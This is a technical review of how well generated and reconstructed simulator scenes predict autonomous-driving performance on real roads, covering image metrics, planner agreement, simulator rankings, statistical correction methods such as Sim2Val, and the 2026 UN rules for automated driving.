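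*VehDyn* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the car in the video moves as its tyres would allow, which both benchmarks mostly leave out. It covered 10,080 combinations of vehicle, speed, manoeuvre, road friction, place and light. CARLA drew the images and CarSim calculated the motion, so the correct motion is known for every frame. Each of 12 models then generated its own version of the clips, and a program recovered the vehicle's motion from the video.

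One check is whether a car's combined braking and cornering stays within the limit set by friction. On snow with a friction coefficient of 0.28, a car can't accelerate at more than about 2.7 m/s² in any direction, so a video in which it brakes at 5 m/s² fails. Other checks compare two clips that differ only in friction or speed to see whether the motion changes in the right direction and by the right amount.

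Wang and colleagues also ran the reference videos through the same program, which gives a ceiling for the models' scores. Ten of the 12 models came within 20% of that ceiling on the vehicle's path, and none reached 92% of it on the checks involving friction and changed conditions. These results alone do not prove that paths are easier, since a model at 90% on both would fit them. Image-quality scores correlated only weakly with correct vehicle motion, which is a clearer result. The reference clips are simulated and show the car from outside, so the models may rank differently on video from a driving system's forward camera.

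### Which scores went with a driving system's errors

An image score is useful to a tester if worse scores go with larger errors by the driving system. Lambertenghi and Stocco (2024) tested 13 existing scores for this relationship in *Assessing Quality Metrics for Neural Reality Gap Input Mitigation in Autonomous Driving Testing*. They used two GANs, pix2pix and CycleGAN, to turn simulator images into realistic ones. They kept versions of each GAN from early, middle and late in training so that image quality varied.

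The researchers used two tasks with matching real and simulated images. The vehicle detector YOLOv3 ran on 1,064 street scenes, and the steering network DAVE-2 ran on 197 frames from a model car on an 11-metre indoor track. They then correlated the image scores with the difference between the network's error on each generated image and its error on the matching real one.

The table gives the range of correlations across the six GAN versions. The signs are set so that a positive number means better images went with smaller errors.

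| Score | Vehicle detector | Steering network |
|---|---|---|
| PSNR | −0.35 to 0.09 | 0.08 to 0.45 |
| SSIM | −0.26 to 0.03 | 0.03 to 0.39 |
| Difference in a network's responses, similar to LPIPS | 0.00 to 0.29 | 0.02 to 0.30 |
| Segmentation, all relevant classes | −0.09 to 0.26 | 0.13 to 0.20 |
| Segmentation, one class | 0.15 to 0.57 | 0.31 to 0.44 |

PSNR was somewhat useful for steering but misleading for vehicle detection, where images with a higher PSNR often had larger errors. FID had a correlation of 0.64 with steering errors and 0.24 with detection errors. Both figures could be largely chance, because FID gives one score per image set and there were only six generated sets for each task.

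Lambertenghi and Stocco devised the scores in the last two rows. They trained a segmentation model on the classes that matter to each task, then compared its output on the generated image with the correct labels. The score that used a single class, vehicles for the detector and road for the steering network, was the only one that correlated with the errors in the expected direction in all 12 cases. It is still a modest predictor, since a correlation of 0.57 accounts for about a third of the variation in the errors, and 0.31 for about a tenth.

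Two later checks, the road validator of Baresi and colleagues and RealWeather's training reward, also cover only the classes that matter to the task. Neither project measured how well its check predicts driving errors. The 2024 study did not include diffusion models or closed-loop tests, so its correlations may not hold for current image models.

Unlike FID and FVD, a score for single images lets a tester discard one bad frame. Lambertenghi and Stocco proposed combining their score with automatic validators for this purpose. The choice of class determines which errors the score can detect. For example, a score limited to vehicles would miss a red traffic light that had turned green.

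## Whether a driving system reacts as it would to real images

Image scores predict a driving system's errors only modestly. A more direct test is to run the system on a generated image and the matching real one, and compare its responses. Testers can measure this response agreement by comparing what the system detects in one frame, for example whether it detects a cyclist, or the path it plans at one moment. At the end of a whole drive, they can compare whether the car arrived, left the road or hit something.

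A driving system's reactions to real and generated images can agree at one level and differ at another. A detector might be 90% sure of a cyclist in the real image and 70% sure in the generated one, yet the planner would leave the cyclist the same gap in both cases. Conversely, a policy may produce plans that each look almost perfect, but if it drifts five centimetres further right every half second on generated images and never corrects for it, it is two metres off after 20 seconds.

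The log has a real frame for every point on the recorded path, so testers can compare simulated frames with real ones there, along with the plans the driving system makes from each. To compare whole drives, they need a real car that drives the same street with the same software.

### One frame and one plan

Cao and colleagues' public benchmark, NAVSIM v2, uses their method of scoring a system from prepared shifted views. To check the benchmark's images, they ran Latent TransFuser, a planner trained only on real images, on real frames and on splatting renderings of the same frames. Besides a path, the planner outputs an overhead map of the road, pavements and vehicles. On the renderings, the overlap between this map and the correct labels fell from 46.0 to 37.6, but the planning score fell only from 62.3 to 61.0.

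The planning score comes from a four-second simulation in which the car follows the plan and nearby cars react. It is a weighted average of progress, time to collision, lane keeping and comfort, multiplied by zero, or sometimes by a half, if the car hits something, leaves the road, drives against traffic or runs a red light. The score measures whether a plan is acceptable, so different plans can score the same. A path that passes a parked van with one metre to spare and a path that leaves 1.5 metres can both get full marks.

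The average can also hide changes that cancel out. The benchmark has 450 real starting frames, so the average would fall by 1.3 points if six scenes dropped from full marks to zero, or if 56 dropped that far and 50 rose from zero to full marks. Cao and colleagues discarded recordings with water drops or lens flare and reconstructions that looked poor, so the result applies to renderings that passed a quality check.

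In the benchmark's second stage, where the planner starts from shifted views, it scored only 44.2. No real frames exist for these views, so the 17-point drop could come from damaged images or from harder situations, such as a car that starts two metres off its path. Cao and colleagues attribute it mainly to the situations, because the map overlap hardly changed between the two sets of renderings (37.6 and 36.9). This is weak evidence, because the overlap had already fallen by eight points on the recorded path with almost no effect on planning. The overlap is therefore a poor guide to which image faults matter to the planner.

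The benchmark's results include a better control, because three of the planners receive no images. One holds the car's current speed, another gets only the car's past motion, and the third, PDM-Closed, gets exact object positions and a map. The table gives two parts of the score, for real frames and for shifted views.

| Planner | Input | Time to collision: real, shifted | Staying on the road: real, shifted |
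|---|---|---|---|
| Latent TransFuser | Camera images | 95.1, 75.6 | 79.5, 70.2 |
| Constant-speed planner | The car's current speed | 87.3, 81.1 | 42.8, 59.1 |
| Motion-history planner | The car's past motion | 92.2, 75.0 | 55.7, 51.9 |
| PDM-Closed | Exact positions and a map | 93.5, 86.6 | 98.8, 90.6 |

All three planners without images had worse time-to-collision scores from the shifted positions, and two also left the road more often. The situations themselves are therefore generally harder. It is still unknown how much the images add, because the four planners differ in skill as well as in input.

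At a distance d from the end of the first plan, a shifted view has the weight

w = exp(−d² / (2 · 0.1))

If d is in metres, a view half a metre away has a weight of 0.29 and one a metre away has a weight of 0.007. One or two views therefore determine most of each scene's second-stage score, so a smear in the nearest view could change the score.

Li, Ni and colleagues (2026) present *DecoupleGS*, a splatting simulator that models the street and the vehicles separately so that testers can add and move cars. They ran the driving policy UniAD on real images and on renderings of the same scenes from four simulators, and measured the average error of UniAD's planned path and the shortest time to a collision.

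| Images | Path error | Shortest time to collision |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.76 m | 3.5 s |
| DecoupleGS | 0.82 m | 3.3 s |
| HUGSIM | 0.94 m | 2.8 s |
| OASim | 1.02 m | 2.9 s |
| RealEngine | 1.15 m | 2.4 s |

UniAD's error was 8% higher in DecoupleGS than on real images and 51% higher in RealEngine. This error is presumably the distance from the path the human driver took, not from the plan UniAD made on real images, since it would then be zero in the first row. Plans that miss the driver's path by 0.76 and 0.82 metres could be six centimetres apart if they err in the same direction, or 1.58 metres apart if one runs to the left of it and the other to the right. The table is therefore good evidence that the worst renderings disturb UniAD, but weaker evidence that the best ones leave its plans unchanged.

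Li and colleagues also report that UniAD had a higher closed-loop driving score in DecoupleGS (0.884) than in OASim (0.748) or RealEngine (0.682), and they treat this as evidence for their simulator. But a simulator that makes driving too easy would also produce a higher score. Finding out which score is right would require real drives through the same scenes.

### From a small error to a failed drive

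If a driving system plans slightly differently on generated images than on real ones, testers need to know whether the difference would matter over a whole drive. Research on open-loop tests has addressed almost the same problem by studying how well small planning errors on recorded frames predict failures in closed loop.

Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, compared error measures with driving scores for 82 models in CARLA. All were versions of one policy, TransFuser, that differed in image network, sensors and length of training, and some had parts of the network switched off at random. Each drove 36 routes averaging 1.5 kilometres. Two error measures that had done well in an earlier, simpler study had correlations of 0.22 and 0.56 with the driving score. The second measure accounts for about a third of the variation in score between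 models.

Aich and colleagues' own measure gives more weight to errors on frames where the model is unsure. They run the model several times on the same frame, each time with different parts switched off, then raise the variance of its outputs to a power and multiply it by the error. With a power of one, an error on a frame with a variance of 0.09 counts nine times as much as an equal error on a frame with a variance of 0.01. This weighting raised the correlation to 0.69, and using several separately trained models to estimate the variance raised it to 0.80. The formula also has tuned weights, and if they were tuned on the same 82 models, these correlations overstate how well the measure works.

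They repeated the test with small remote-controlled vehicles. During brief staged encounters with traffic lights and crossing toys, the weighted error had the highest correlation with every closed-loop measure. On longer outdoor routes, the plain error correlated better with the driving score.

The same method could make tests of generated images more sensitive. Most frames in a log show routine driving, where a policy will plan nearly the same path on any reasonable image. An average over all frames would therefore show good agreement even if the policy reacted quite differently to real and generated images in the few frames where its braking decision was uncertain.

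Aich and colleagues also found that the score from the first version of NAVSIM correlated less strongly with closed-loop driving in CARLA than NAVSIM's developers had found with nuPlan, a simulator without camera images. They suspect the score assumes overly accommodating traffic. So an open-loop score that predicts results in one simulator may not predict them in another.

### Whole drives in OmniDreams and NuRec

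NVIDIA compared whole drives in the AlpaSim simulator using images from either its world model, OmniDreams, or its reconstruction tool, NuRec. The traffic program, physics and starting positions stayed the same, so any difference in the results came from the images.

NVIDIA ran four policies through 501 scenes for 20 seconds each. Three were versions of Alpamayo 1.5, a policy with about 10 billion parameters, that used four cameras, two cameras or one. The fourth was OmniDreams itself, retrained to output a path instead of video. The retrained OmniDreams had the fewest collisions and road departures combined in both simulators, followed by Alpamayo with four cameras, two cameras and one.

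*NVIDIA OmniDreams* concludes that the world model is "a faithful proxy of the real world" for comparing policies. The experiment tested only whether OmniDreams ranks policies as NuRec does, so the conclusion also depends on NuRec ranking them as real driving would.

To support the second step, NVIDIA counts an incident only if the car is within four metres of the recorded path, where a reconstruction should still resemble the recording. But four metres is more than the width of a lane, and plain splatting already loses much of its accuracy one lane over. The rule also leaves out drives farther from the path, where a world model should be most useful. NVIDIA replayed the same paths through both simulators and found that the FVD of NuRec's video rose quickly with distance from the recorded path, while that of OmniDreams stayed much steadier. Far from the path, NuRec is no longer a good reference,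 and the comparison has no other reference to use.

The matching order is also less surprising than it looks. In any usable simulator, a policy trained on four cameras should drive worse with fewer. Only the position of the retrained OmniDreams policy was in doubt, and with four possible places, a simulator that placed it at random would have matched NuRec one time in four. The policy may also have an advantage in OmniDreams, because it learned from much of the same video as the model that generates the images. That cannot explain its lead in NuRec, but it could have kept the policy in first place in OmniDreams even if the images there distorted how other policies drove.

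Two further details limit the result. In both simulators, the policies planned only every 533 milliseconds, to match the pace at which OmniDreams generates video, whereas NVIDIA's usual test of Alpamayo lets it plan ten times a second. In that faster test, on 574 scenes, Alpamayo had collisions in 6.9% of runs and the retrained OmniDreams in 4.2%. Most were collisions from behind (5.3% and 3.0% of runs). Front collisions were almost equal, at 1.0% and 0.9%, or about six scenes and five. If the mix was similar in the comparison of simulators, the ranking depended largely on whether a following car ran into the tested one, which may reflect the traffic program more than the images.

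Two simulators can also rank policies in the same order but give different incident rates. For example, four policies could have rates of 2%, 4%, 6% and 8% in one simulator and 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% in the other.

### Simulated runs beside real ones

Jannussi and colleagues compared their policy's driving in the rebuilt Munich street with its driving in a real car. The policy finished every run in both, but its simulated path differed from the real car's. The Fréchet distance, roughly the largest gap between two cars that follow the two paths from start to finish, was 2.22 metres. When the simulated car was outside the corridor of the real drives, it was on average 0.49 metres beyond the edge. Its steering was also about a quarter less jerky than on the road.

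Three clean runs prove little about the failure rate, since a policy that failed 63% of the time would still finish three in a row one time in twenty. The policy also controlled only the steering, at a fixed 20 km/h, on a street with parked cars but no reconstructed moving traffic. The runs therefore did not test whether it would have braked for the same things in both settings.

The half-metre error could come from the rebuilt images, from CARLA's model of how a car moves, or from a misalignment between the map and the reconstruction. An experiment on a small car shows how to separate such causes. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, ran matched tests on indoor tracks in four settings:

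- **Simulation.** A game engine supplied both the sensor data and the car's motion.
- **Real car, simulated sensors.** The physical car drove on the track, but the driving system received game-engine sensor data for the car's actual position.
- **Mixed reality.** The physical car used its own sensors, and a program added virtual obstacles to the data.
- **Real driving.** The car, the sensors and the obstacles were all physical.

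They tested two driving systems. One was a network trained on about 180,000 real camera images from the first room. The other was a modular system that found obstacles with a depth sensor and planned a path around them. Neither failed in any setting on an easy track with obstacles in plain view. The table gives the failures on a harder track, with one obstacle in a bend and another just after it, and in a second room that was not in the network's training images.

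| System and track | Real | Simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, hard track | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Depth-sensor system, hard track | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera network, new room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not run | 3 of 3 |
| Depth-sensor system, new room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not run | 0 of 3 |

The camera network failed on the hard track in simulation but not in reality. Replacing the simulated car's motion with the real car's motion did not help, but replacing the game-engine images with real ones removed every failure. The added obstacles still came from the game engine, so the look of the simulated room, rather than of the obstacles, probably caused the failures. In the new room, the network completed three runs in the same simulator that it could not complete in reality. Testers therefore cannot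 correct for the gap between simulation and reality by assuming that the simulator is always too hard or always too easy.

For the depth-sensor system, Lambertenghi and colleagues separated perception from the car's motion more directly by giving the planner the true obstacle positions instead of sensor data. The planner then completed all eight runs on the real track and all eight in simulation, and the Fréchet distance between simulated and real paths fell from 1.37 to 0.25 metres. The failures on the real track had come from perception, and they did not appear in simulation because the simulated depth data were too clean.

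The simulated car's motion was also wrong. Given the same throttle commands, the distance it covered was off by 0.87 metres over a real distance of 2.87 metres, and the radius of its left turns was 0.81 metres smaller than the real 1.79 metres. These errors had little effect in the closed-loop runs, probably because the controller keeps correcting the car's path from its current position. They might matter more for a full-size car in an emergency stop, because a controller cannot correct an error in braking distance once there is no road left to stop in.

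The study used a small, slow car, few runs and a fairly simple game engine. Reconstructed or generated images would probably narrow the perception gap but not fix the errors in the car's motion.

### The same failure rate with different failures

A driving system can have the same failure rate on the road and in a simulator but fail in mostly different scenes. For example, if it is tested on the same 100 scenes in both settings, it might fail in 10 scenes each time, with only two scenes causing failures in both.

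| | Fails on the road | Passes on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Fails in the simulator | 2 | 8 |
| Passes in the simulator | 8 | 82 |

The simulator is nearly useless for finding defects, although it looks exact because the failure rate is 10% both in simulation and on the road. Eight of its 10 failures do not occur on the road, and engineers who investigate them will miss eight of the 10 that do.

The two results match in 84 of the 100 scenes, but two unrelated sets of 10 failures would match in 82 on average. They would share one failure on average, and two or more about one time in four. These results are therefore barely distinguishable from those of a simulator in which the system fails in 10 scenes picked at random.

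With a different simulator, the system might fail in only five scenes, all among the 10 where it fails on the road. The simulated failure rate would be half the real one, but every simulated failure would be genuine. This simulator would be better for finding defects, while the other would be better for estimating the overall failure rate, as long as its errors keep cancelling out.

Perfect overlap is too strict a standard, because a real car does not always fail in the same place either. The depth-sensor system on the small car failed in four of eight runs on one real track. Suppose the system fails half the time in 20 of the 100 scenes and never in the other 80. On average, each real drive through all the scenes produces 10 failures, and two real drives share five. A tester who repeats the real drives would find this ceiling of five and judge the simulator's two shared failures against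 it.

Comparisons that report only average rates cannot show whether a policy fails in the same scenes in both simulators. The four policies in NVIDIA's comparison ranked the same in OmniDreams and NuRec, but they could have done so while failing in different scenes. Both simulators ran the same 501 scenes, so the test could also show how many failures they share.

### Whether simulators rank policies alike

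If several independent simulators rank the same policies in the same order, that order is less likely to come from the faults of one simulator. In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran seven policies on three simulators that rebuild real drives: AlpaSim with NuRec scenes, HUGSIM, and Odyssey, which uses longer routes. They also scored six of the policies on real frames with NAVSIM.

One of the seven is openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance model in use on real roads. It keeps its lane and follows the car ahead but cannot turn at junctions. The researchers adapted it into Lao Siji by adding route information and training it further in AlpaSim scenes. The organisers of a 2026 AlpaSim competition had also trained py123d_garage in the simulator. The other four policies had not been trained there.

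| Policy | AlpaSim | HUGSIM | Odyssey | NAVSIM, real frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lao Siji | 0.907 | 0.460 | 49.4 | 88.7 |
| py123d_garage | 0.774 | 0.457 | 55.2 | 88.6 |
| openpilot | 0.377 | 0.182 | 11.2 | 80.5 |
| DrivoR | 0.349 | 0.322 | 24.4 | 90.1 |
| WA-JEPA | 0.331 | 0.461 | 36.2 | 91.7 |
| AutoVLA | 0.185 | 0.280 | 13.6 | 89.2 |
| UniAD | 0.119 | 0.327 | 4.6 | – |

The rank correlation is 0.21 between AlpaSim and HUGSIM, 0.71 between AlpaSim and Odyssey, and 0.64 between HUGSIM and Odyssey. With only seven policies, these are rough estimates. Some of the disagreement is minor because it involves policies with nearly equal scores. The top three scores in HUGSIM differ by 0.004, far less than their margin of error, and the third to fifth places in AlpaSim are within 0.05 of one another. All three simulators rank Lao Siji and py123d_garage among the top three.

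The two simulators' results differ most clearly for openpilot, which is level with DrivoR and WA-JEPA in AlpaSim but last by a wide margin in HUGSIM. In AlpaSim, a run scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or strays four metres from the route, and otherwise scores by its progress. Openpilot scored zero in 247 of the 433 scenes and must have averaged about 0.88 in the rest, which means that it kept moving. In HUGSIM it often stopped, and it completed only 22% of the route on average. The scenes, traffic and scoring rules also differ between the simulators, so the images may not be the cause. But a developer who used only one simulator would get a very different idea of how openpilot fails depending on which one they chose.

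WA-JEPA, DrivoR, AutoVLA and openpilot, the four policies that have scores on all four tests and were not trained in AlpaSim, rank in the same order in NAVSIM as in HUGSIM and Odyssey. The two policies trained in AlpaSim rank at or near the top in closed loop but not in NAVSIM. One reason may be that they learned to recover from their own mistakes, which adds little to a score on recorded frames. These NAVSIM scores come from real frames alone, which Cao and colleagues advise against because it leaves out the shifted views that test recovery.

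A policy trained in a simulator may learn the simulator's quirks as well as better driving. When Gao and colleagues trained openpilot only on human driving logs, its AlpaSim score rose from 0.377 to 0.766. Rounds of training in rebuilt scenes added another 0.142. The full recipe also raised openpilot's score from 0.182 to 0.460 in HUGSIM, where it had never trained. Much of what it learned was therefore not specific to AlpaSim. The Odyssey result is weaker evidence, because the training data overlapped with 68 of its 100 routes.

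KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) reports that a newer version of py123d_garage, with the same weights throughout, performed about as well as the best comparable policy on each of six benchmarks. It was trained to imitate human drivers on roughly 1,800 hours of driving, only seven of them from AlpaSim's rebuilt scenes, with no closed-loop training. One set of weights can therefore do well in several simulators. The result does not show that the simulators would rate a fixed group of policies consistently, because KE:SAI compared its policy with a different one on each benchmark.

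Some differences between results are not caused by the images. Gao and colleagues' policy, Lao Siji, does not steer the simulated car directly. A separate program slows the car behind other vehicles, limits its speed in bends and passes a corrected path to the simulator's controller. Lao Siji scored 0.908 in AlpaSim with that program and 0.785 with the same weights without it. Removing only two minor rules and the part that keeps a distance from the car ahead raised the number of scenes with front collisions from 15 to 76. When the controller received the uncorrected path, the car spun in 32 of the 433 scenes, because the controller began to steer whenever the path required harder braking than the brakes could provide. AlpaSim would record each spin as a failure of the policy, even if the images were perfect.

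## What a result in a generated scene says about driving on the road

Suppose a driving system completes 1,000 generated scenes without a crash. If its true crash rate in such scenes were above 0.3%, a clean record of that length would occur less than one time in 20. That limit applies to the simulator. To claim the same for the road, a developer needs four premises:

- Each scene shows the road, objects and positions it is meant to show.
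- The system responds to the images as it would to real ones.
- The car and the other road users move as they would on a real street.
- The tested scenes cover what the road brings, in known proportions.

An image model may leave out the hazard being tested, and a system that drives over the empty crossing then passes. How much this matters depends on which hazards are missing. Suppose the model omits the pedestrian from 20 of 1,000 crossing scenes and the system passes all 1,000. If the omissions are random, only 980 of the passes are valid tests, and the 0.3% upper limit on the crash rate hardly changes. But distant pedestrians in dark clothes are hard for an image model to draw and hard for a driving system to detect. If the 20 missing pedestrians are the ones the system would have hit, its true crash rate is 2%, even though it passed every test. Developers can catch some of these omissions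 by using a detector to count the pedestrians in each image, and by reviewing the passes in which the car never slowed down, as would usually happen if the pedestrian were missing.

The evidence that a system responds the same way in simulation and on the road consists mostly of averages and rankings, which can match even when the system fails in different scenes. Suppose a crash-free record in simulation would limit the real crash rate to 0.3% if the simulator reproduced every real failure. If it reproduces only a share h of them, the limit rises to 0.3% divided by h, or 1.5% for a simulator that reproduces two real failures in ten. A developer can measure h by driving the same scenes in both settings, then report the higher limit. This works for junctions and parked cars, but for a moose at night the developer has to assume that h is the same as in ordinary scenes, and matched drives past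 parked cars are weak evidence for that.

Movement in a generated scene may be unrealistic for two reasons. The physics engine may use the wrong friction, as in the snow example, and generated traffic tends to be as accommodating as the traffic in its training data. Engineers can check the friction by braking the real car on a wet test track and comparing its stopping distances with the simulated ones. Testers don't have to know how another driver would react, because they can run the scene with drivers who yield, hesitate or accelerate. A system that passes with all of them passes whichever reaction is realistic. Testers still need data on real drivers to decide how extreme the behavior should get, since no system can avoid a driver who aims at it.

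Coverage is the hardest premise to defend. The failure rate on the road is a sum over types of scene:

rate = Σ f_c · p_c

Here f_c is how often the car meets scenes of type c per million kilometres, and p_c is the share of them in which it fails. A simulator can estimate p_c, but f_c has to come from driving on the road. If a fleet has met three flooded roads in a million kilometres, the true frequency could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8. A system that fails at one flooded road in 20 would then fail there between 0.03 and 0.44 times per million kilometres. More simulation cannot narrow that range, and the sum omits any type of scene that nobody has thought of. Developers can limit their claims to a smaller operational design domain by keeping their cars out of conditions that the tests don't cover, which leaves fewer terms in the sum.

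### What a failure proves

A simulated crash can expose a defect even if nobody knows how often the scene occurs, as long as the scene is possible. With a single run to examine, engineers can search the images for a smear or a missing lane line, generate the scene again with different random noise, or stage the encounter on a closed track. A planner's written reasoning or a control with real objects, as in the ReactBench-AD tests, can also help rule out faulty images as the cause.

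A false failure does less harm than a false pass, because engineers who investigate it lose only time, whereas a real failure that the simulator misses looks like any other pass.

Some simulator results are stronger evidence when testers know whether the simulator makes driving easier or harder than it is on the road. If the images are unusually clear and the traffic is courteous, a crash is good evidence of a defect, but a pass means little. A pass is convincing when the images are blurred and the traffic is aggressive, though a crash under those conditions is doubtful evidence of a defect. The direction of the error can change, as it did in the indoor experiments with a small car, so testers have to establish it for each system and setting.

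A failure in a generated scene does not show how often the system would crash on the road, and it counts against the system only if a careful driver could have avoided the collision. Retraining on false failures may do harm, since the system could learn to brake for smears in the generated images.

### Correcting a few road results with many simulated ones

Road tests are accurate but few, while simulated tests are plentiful but wrong by an unknown amount. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, combine the two. Their method needs n scenes that the system drove on the road and again in the simulator, and k further scenes that it drove only in the simulator. For a measure such as the distance to the nearest vehicle, the estimate is:

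estimate = average of (F − β · G) over the n paired scenes + average of β · G over the k others

F is the road result, G is the simulated result, and β is the weight given to the simulator. Suppose the average distance in 100 road scenes is 10.5 metres. The simulator gives an average of 10.0 metres for the same 100 scenes and 9.0 for 900 others, so the road scenes had more space than usual. With a β of 0.9, the estimate drops to 10.5 − 0.9 · (10.0 − 9.0), or 9.6 metres. If the simulator overestimated every distance by two metres, both of its averages would rise by two metres and the error would cancel.

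The best choice of β gives the estimate this variance:

(s² / n) · (1 − r² · k / (n + k))

Here s² is the variance of the road result from scene to scene, so s²/n is the variance with road tests alone. The correlation between road and simulated results is r. With 100 scenes tested both ways, 900 tested only in simulation and a correlation of 0.9, the variance falls by 73%, the same reduction as adding about 270 road scenes. With a correlation of 0.3, it falls by 8%, the same as adding about nine. More simulation cannot make up for a low correlation, because the reduction never exceeds r², however large k, the number of scenes tested only in simulation, becomes.

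Luo and colleagues tested the method on real driving, using a simulator that rebuilds recorded drives. The same driving policy had driven both the real and simulated cars.

| Road type | Paired scenes | Simulated only | Reduction in variance, distance to nearest vehicle | Reduction in variance, distance from lane centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junctions | 138 | 781 | 82.9% | 81.7% |
| Curved roads | 75 | 423 | 69.5% | 74.3% |

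At junctions, the estimated distance to the nearest vehicle fell from 10.6 to 9.6 (presumably metres), and its standard error fell from 1.0 to 0.4. Road tests alone would have needed 807 scenes for the same precision. One entry contains a mistake, because the variances printed beside the 74.3% imply a 92% reduction in variance, but the formula allows at most 85% with those numbers of scenes.

The correlations behind these results were very high, at 0.995 for the distance at junctions, which may be partly due to the choice of measure. The distance to the nearest vehicle depends heavily on where the traffic was in the log, and a junction that was crowded in the log is also crowded in the rebuilt scene. A high correlation on this measure is therefore only modest evidence that the policy reacts to the generated images as it would to real ones.

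The method reduced variance much less for a four-legged robot. The robot's errors in following speed commands in simulation had a correlation of only 0.07 with its real errors, and adding 400 simulated runs to 200 real ones cut the variance by 0.3%. Training a small network to predict the real error from the simulated error and the command raised the correlation to 0.62, but the training used 50 of the 200 pairs, and the total reduction in variance was about 6%.

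The formula also applies to crashes if a failure is scored as 1 and a pass as 0. In the earlier example of 100 scenes, the simulator with two of its ten failures also occurring on the road has exactly the right failure rate, but its correlation is only 0.11, so 900 extra runs would cut the variance by about 1%. The other simulator finds half of the real failures and no false ones. Its failure rate is half the real rate, but with its correlation of 0.69, the same extra runs would cut the variance by 43%. Once there are paired road tests to correct the average, the simulator that finds defects better is also better for estimating the failure rate.

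However, testers can measure the correlation only where real counterparts exist. If a system fails in one scene in 10,000, then 100 paired scenes will contain no real failure 99 times out of 100. The road results are then all zero, so β comes out as zero and the simulated runs drop out of the estimate. Using the correlation from ordinary junctions instead would again assume what testers need to show. The method is therefore least informative about the rare events that developers generate scenes for.

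Luo and colleagues list two more limits. The method estimates only an average, so it does not measure the worst cases, and it assumes that all the scenes, real and simulated, are random draws from the driving the system will face. Generated scenes are usually chosen because they are difficult. If the 900 extra scenes in the example were chosen that way, their average of 9.0 metres would be partly due to that selection, and the corrected estimate would be too low.

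### What companies claim and disclose

NVIDIA cites the 83% reduction as evidence that its AlpaSim simulator is realistic enough to improve validation on real roads. AlpaSim is open source and comes with about 900 reconstructed 20-second scenes, so anyone with the hardware can run a policy in it. Repeating the comparison with the road would also require real drives by the same policy through the same scenes.

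*Wayve's GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation* (James, 2025) reports the company's statements that tests in GAIA-3, the successor to GAIA-2, closely mirror real driving results and that five times fewer synthetic tests are rejected. The announcement gives no data for either. To judge the first, readers need at least the number of matched drives, the measure used and the size of the differences. The second could describe a fall in the rejection rate from 50% to 10% or from 5% to 1%, and a more lenient filter could lower the rate as much as a better model. Testers also need to know how many accepted scenes are invalid, which a rejection rate doesn't show.

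In DriveSafeSim, a project that the UK government funds, Wayve and the University of Warwick are studying whether developers can rely on models such as GAIA-3 when they evaluate safety. As an outside partner, Warwick could supply the missing comparison if the project publishes its matched results.

Waabi, which develops self-driving lorries, has a method that avoids one of the four premises. *The ultimate driving test for AI* (Urtasun, 2025) describes a real lorry on a test track. An onboard simulator alters the lorry's camera and laser data within a few milliseconds to add traffic, pedestrians or road works. The lorry's own movement needs no simulation, since its real tyres and brakes determine where it stops. The added road users and their behaviour are still generated. Urtasun, Waabi's founder, calls the simulator's realism groundbreaking but gives no figure for it. With this setup, Waabi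 could check the realism directly and fairly easily by running the same manoeuvre once past a real dummy and once past a generated one, and publishing both braking curves.

For any of these claims, the most useful disclosure would be how many matched scenes the system failed in both settings, only on the road, only in the simulator, and in neither. The company would also have to state how it chose the scenes, which ones it discarded, and which versions of the driving system and the image model it used. The number of real failures matters more than the number of drives. To show with 95% confidence that a simulator reproduces at least 80% of failures, a company needs 14 real failures, all reproduced. The company could make the test harder to tune by giving its predictions for a route to an independent laboratory before the real car drives there.

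### What the UN rules ask of a simulator

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reports that a system must drive at least as well as a competent human and that manufacturers must show this through simulation, track tests and trials on real roads. Virtual testing tools must meet strict credibility criteria.

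The rules have two legal forms with the same technical content. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* explains that countries write the Global Technical Regulation into their own law and may let manufacturers certify themselves. Under UN Regulation 185, the other form, an authority approves the vehicle type and other participating countries recognise the approval. UN News expected the rules to take effect about a month after adoption, but Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* gives January 2027 for Regulation 185.

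Neither form sets a pass mark for a simulator. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group said that the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough) and monitoring after launch than on strict test methods. London, an engineer at the simulation company rFpro, writes in *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, a commentary on the draft, that manufacturers must document each simulation toolchain's suitable uses, limits, assumptions, sources of uncertainty and estimated numerical errors. They must also explain any difference between simulated and real results. The quality required depends on the risk.

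Regulation 185 also requires a documented method for choosing scenarios, with metrics and targets, according to paragraphs quoted by Foretellix, which sells tools for measuring coverage. Assessors judge virtual, track and road tests together, and the safety case must provide "reasonable coverage of foreseeable operating conditions and events". An annex lists the behaviour of animals in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists, so a manufacturer may need scenes with moose even if it has never recorded any.

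A generative model could meet these demands within a narrow scope. For a model like OmniDreams, a manufacturer might declare it valid for daytime runs of up to 20 seconds on types of road that its fleet has already driven. The manufacturer would list limits such as the drift in image quality, the half-second between decisions, and the layout's failure to specify brake lights and traffic-light colours. The error estimates could cover how far the drawn lane lines are from their positions in the layout, how many pedestrians are missing at each distance, and how often the driving system fails on matched real and generated drives. Because the same layout can produce a different street with each random seed, the manufacturer would also have to store the video, along with the prompt, the seed and the model version. It would have to repeat much of this work if it retrained the image model.

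London says that rFpro checks its lighting and fog against physical theory. A learned model has no fog equation to check, so its scenes have to be compared with real footage, and few manufacturers have footage of rare events such as tornadoes. A sensible safety case could use scenes without matching footage to search for failures, without counting passes as evidence of safety.

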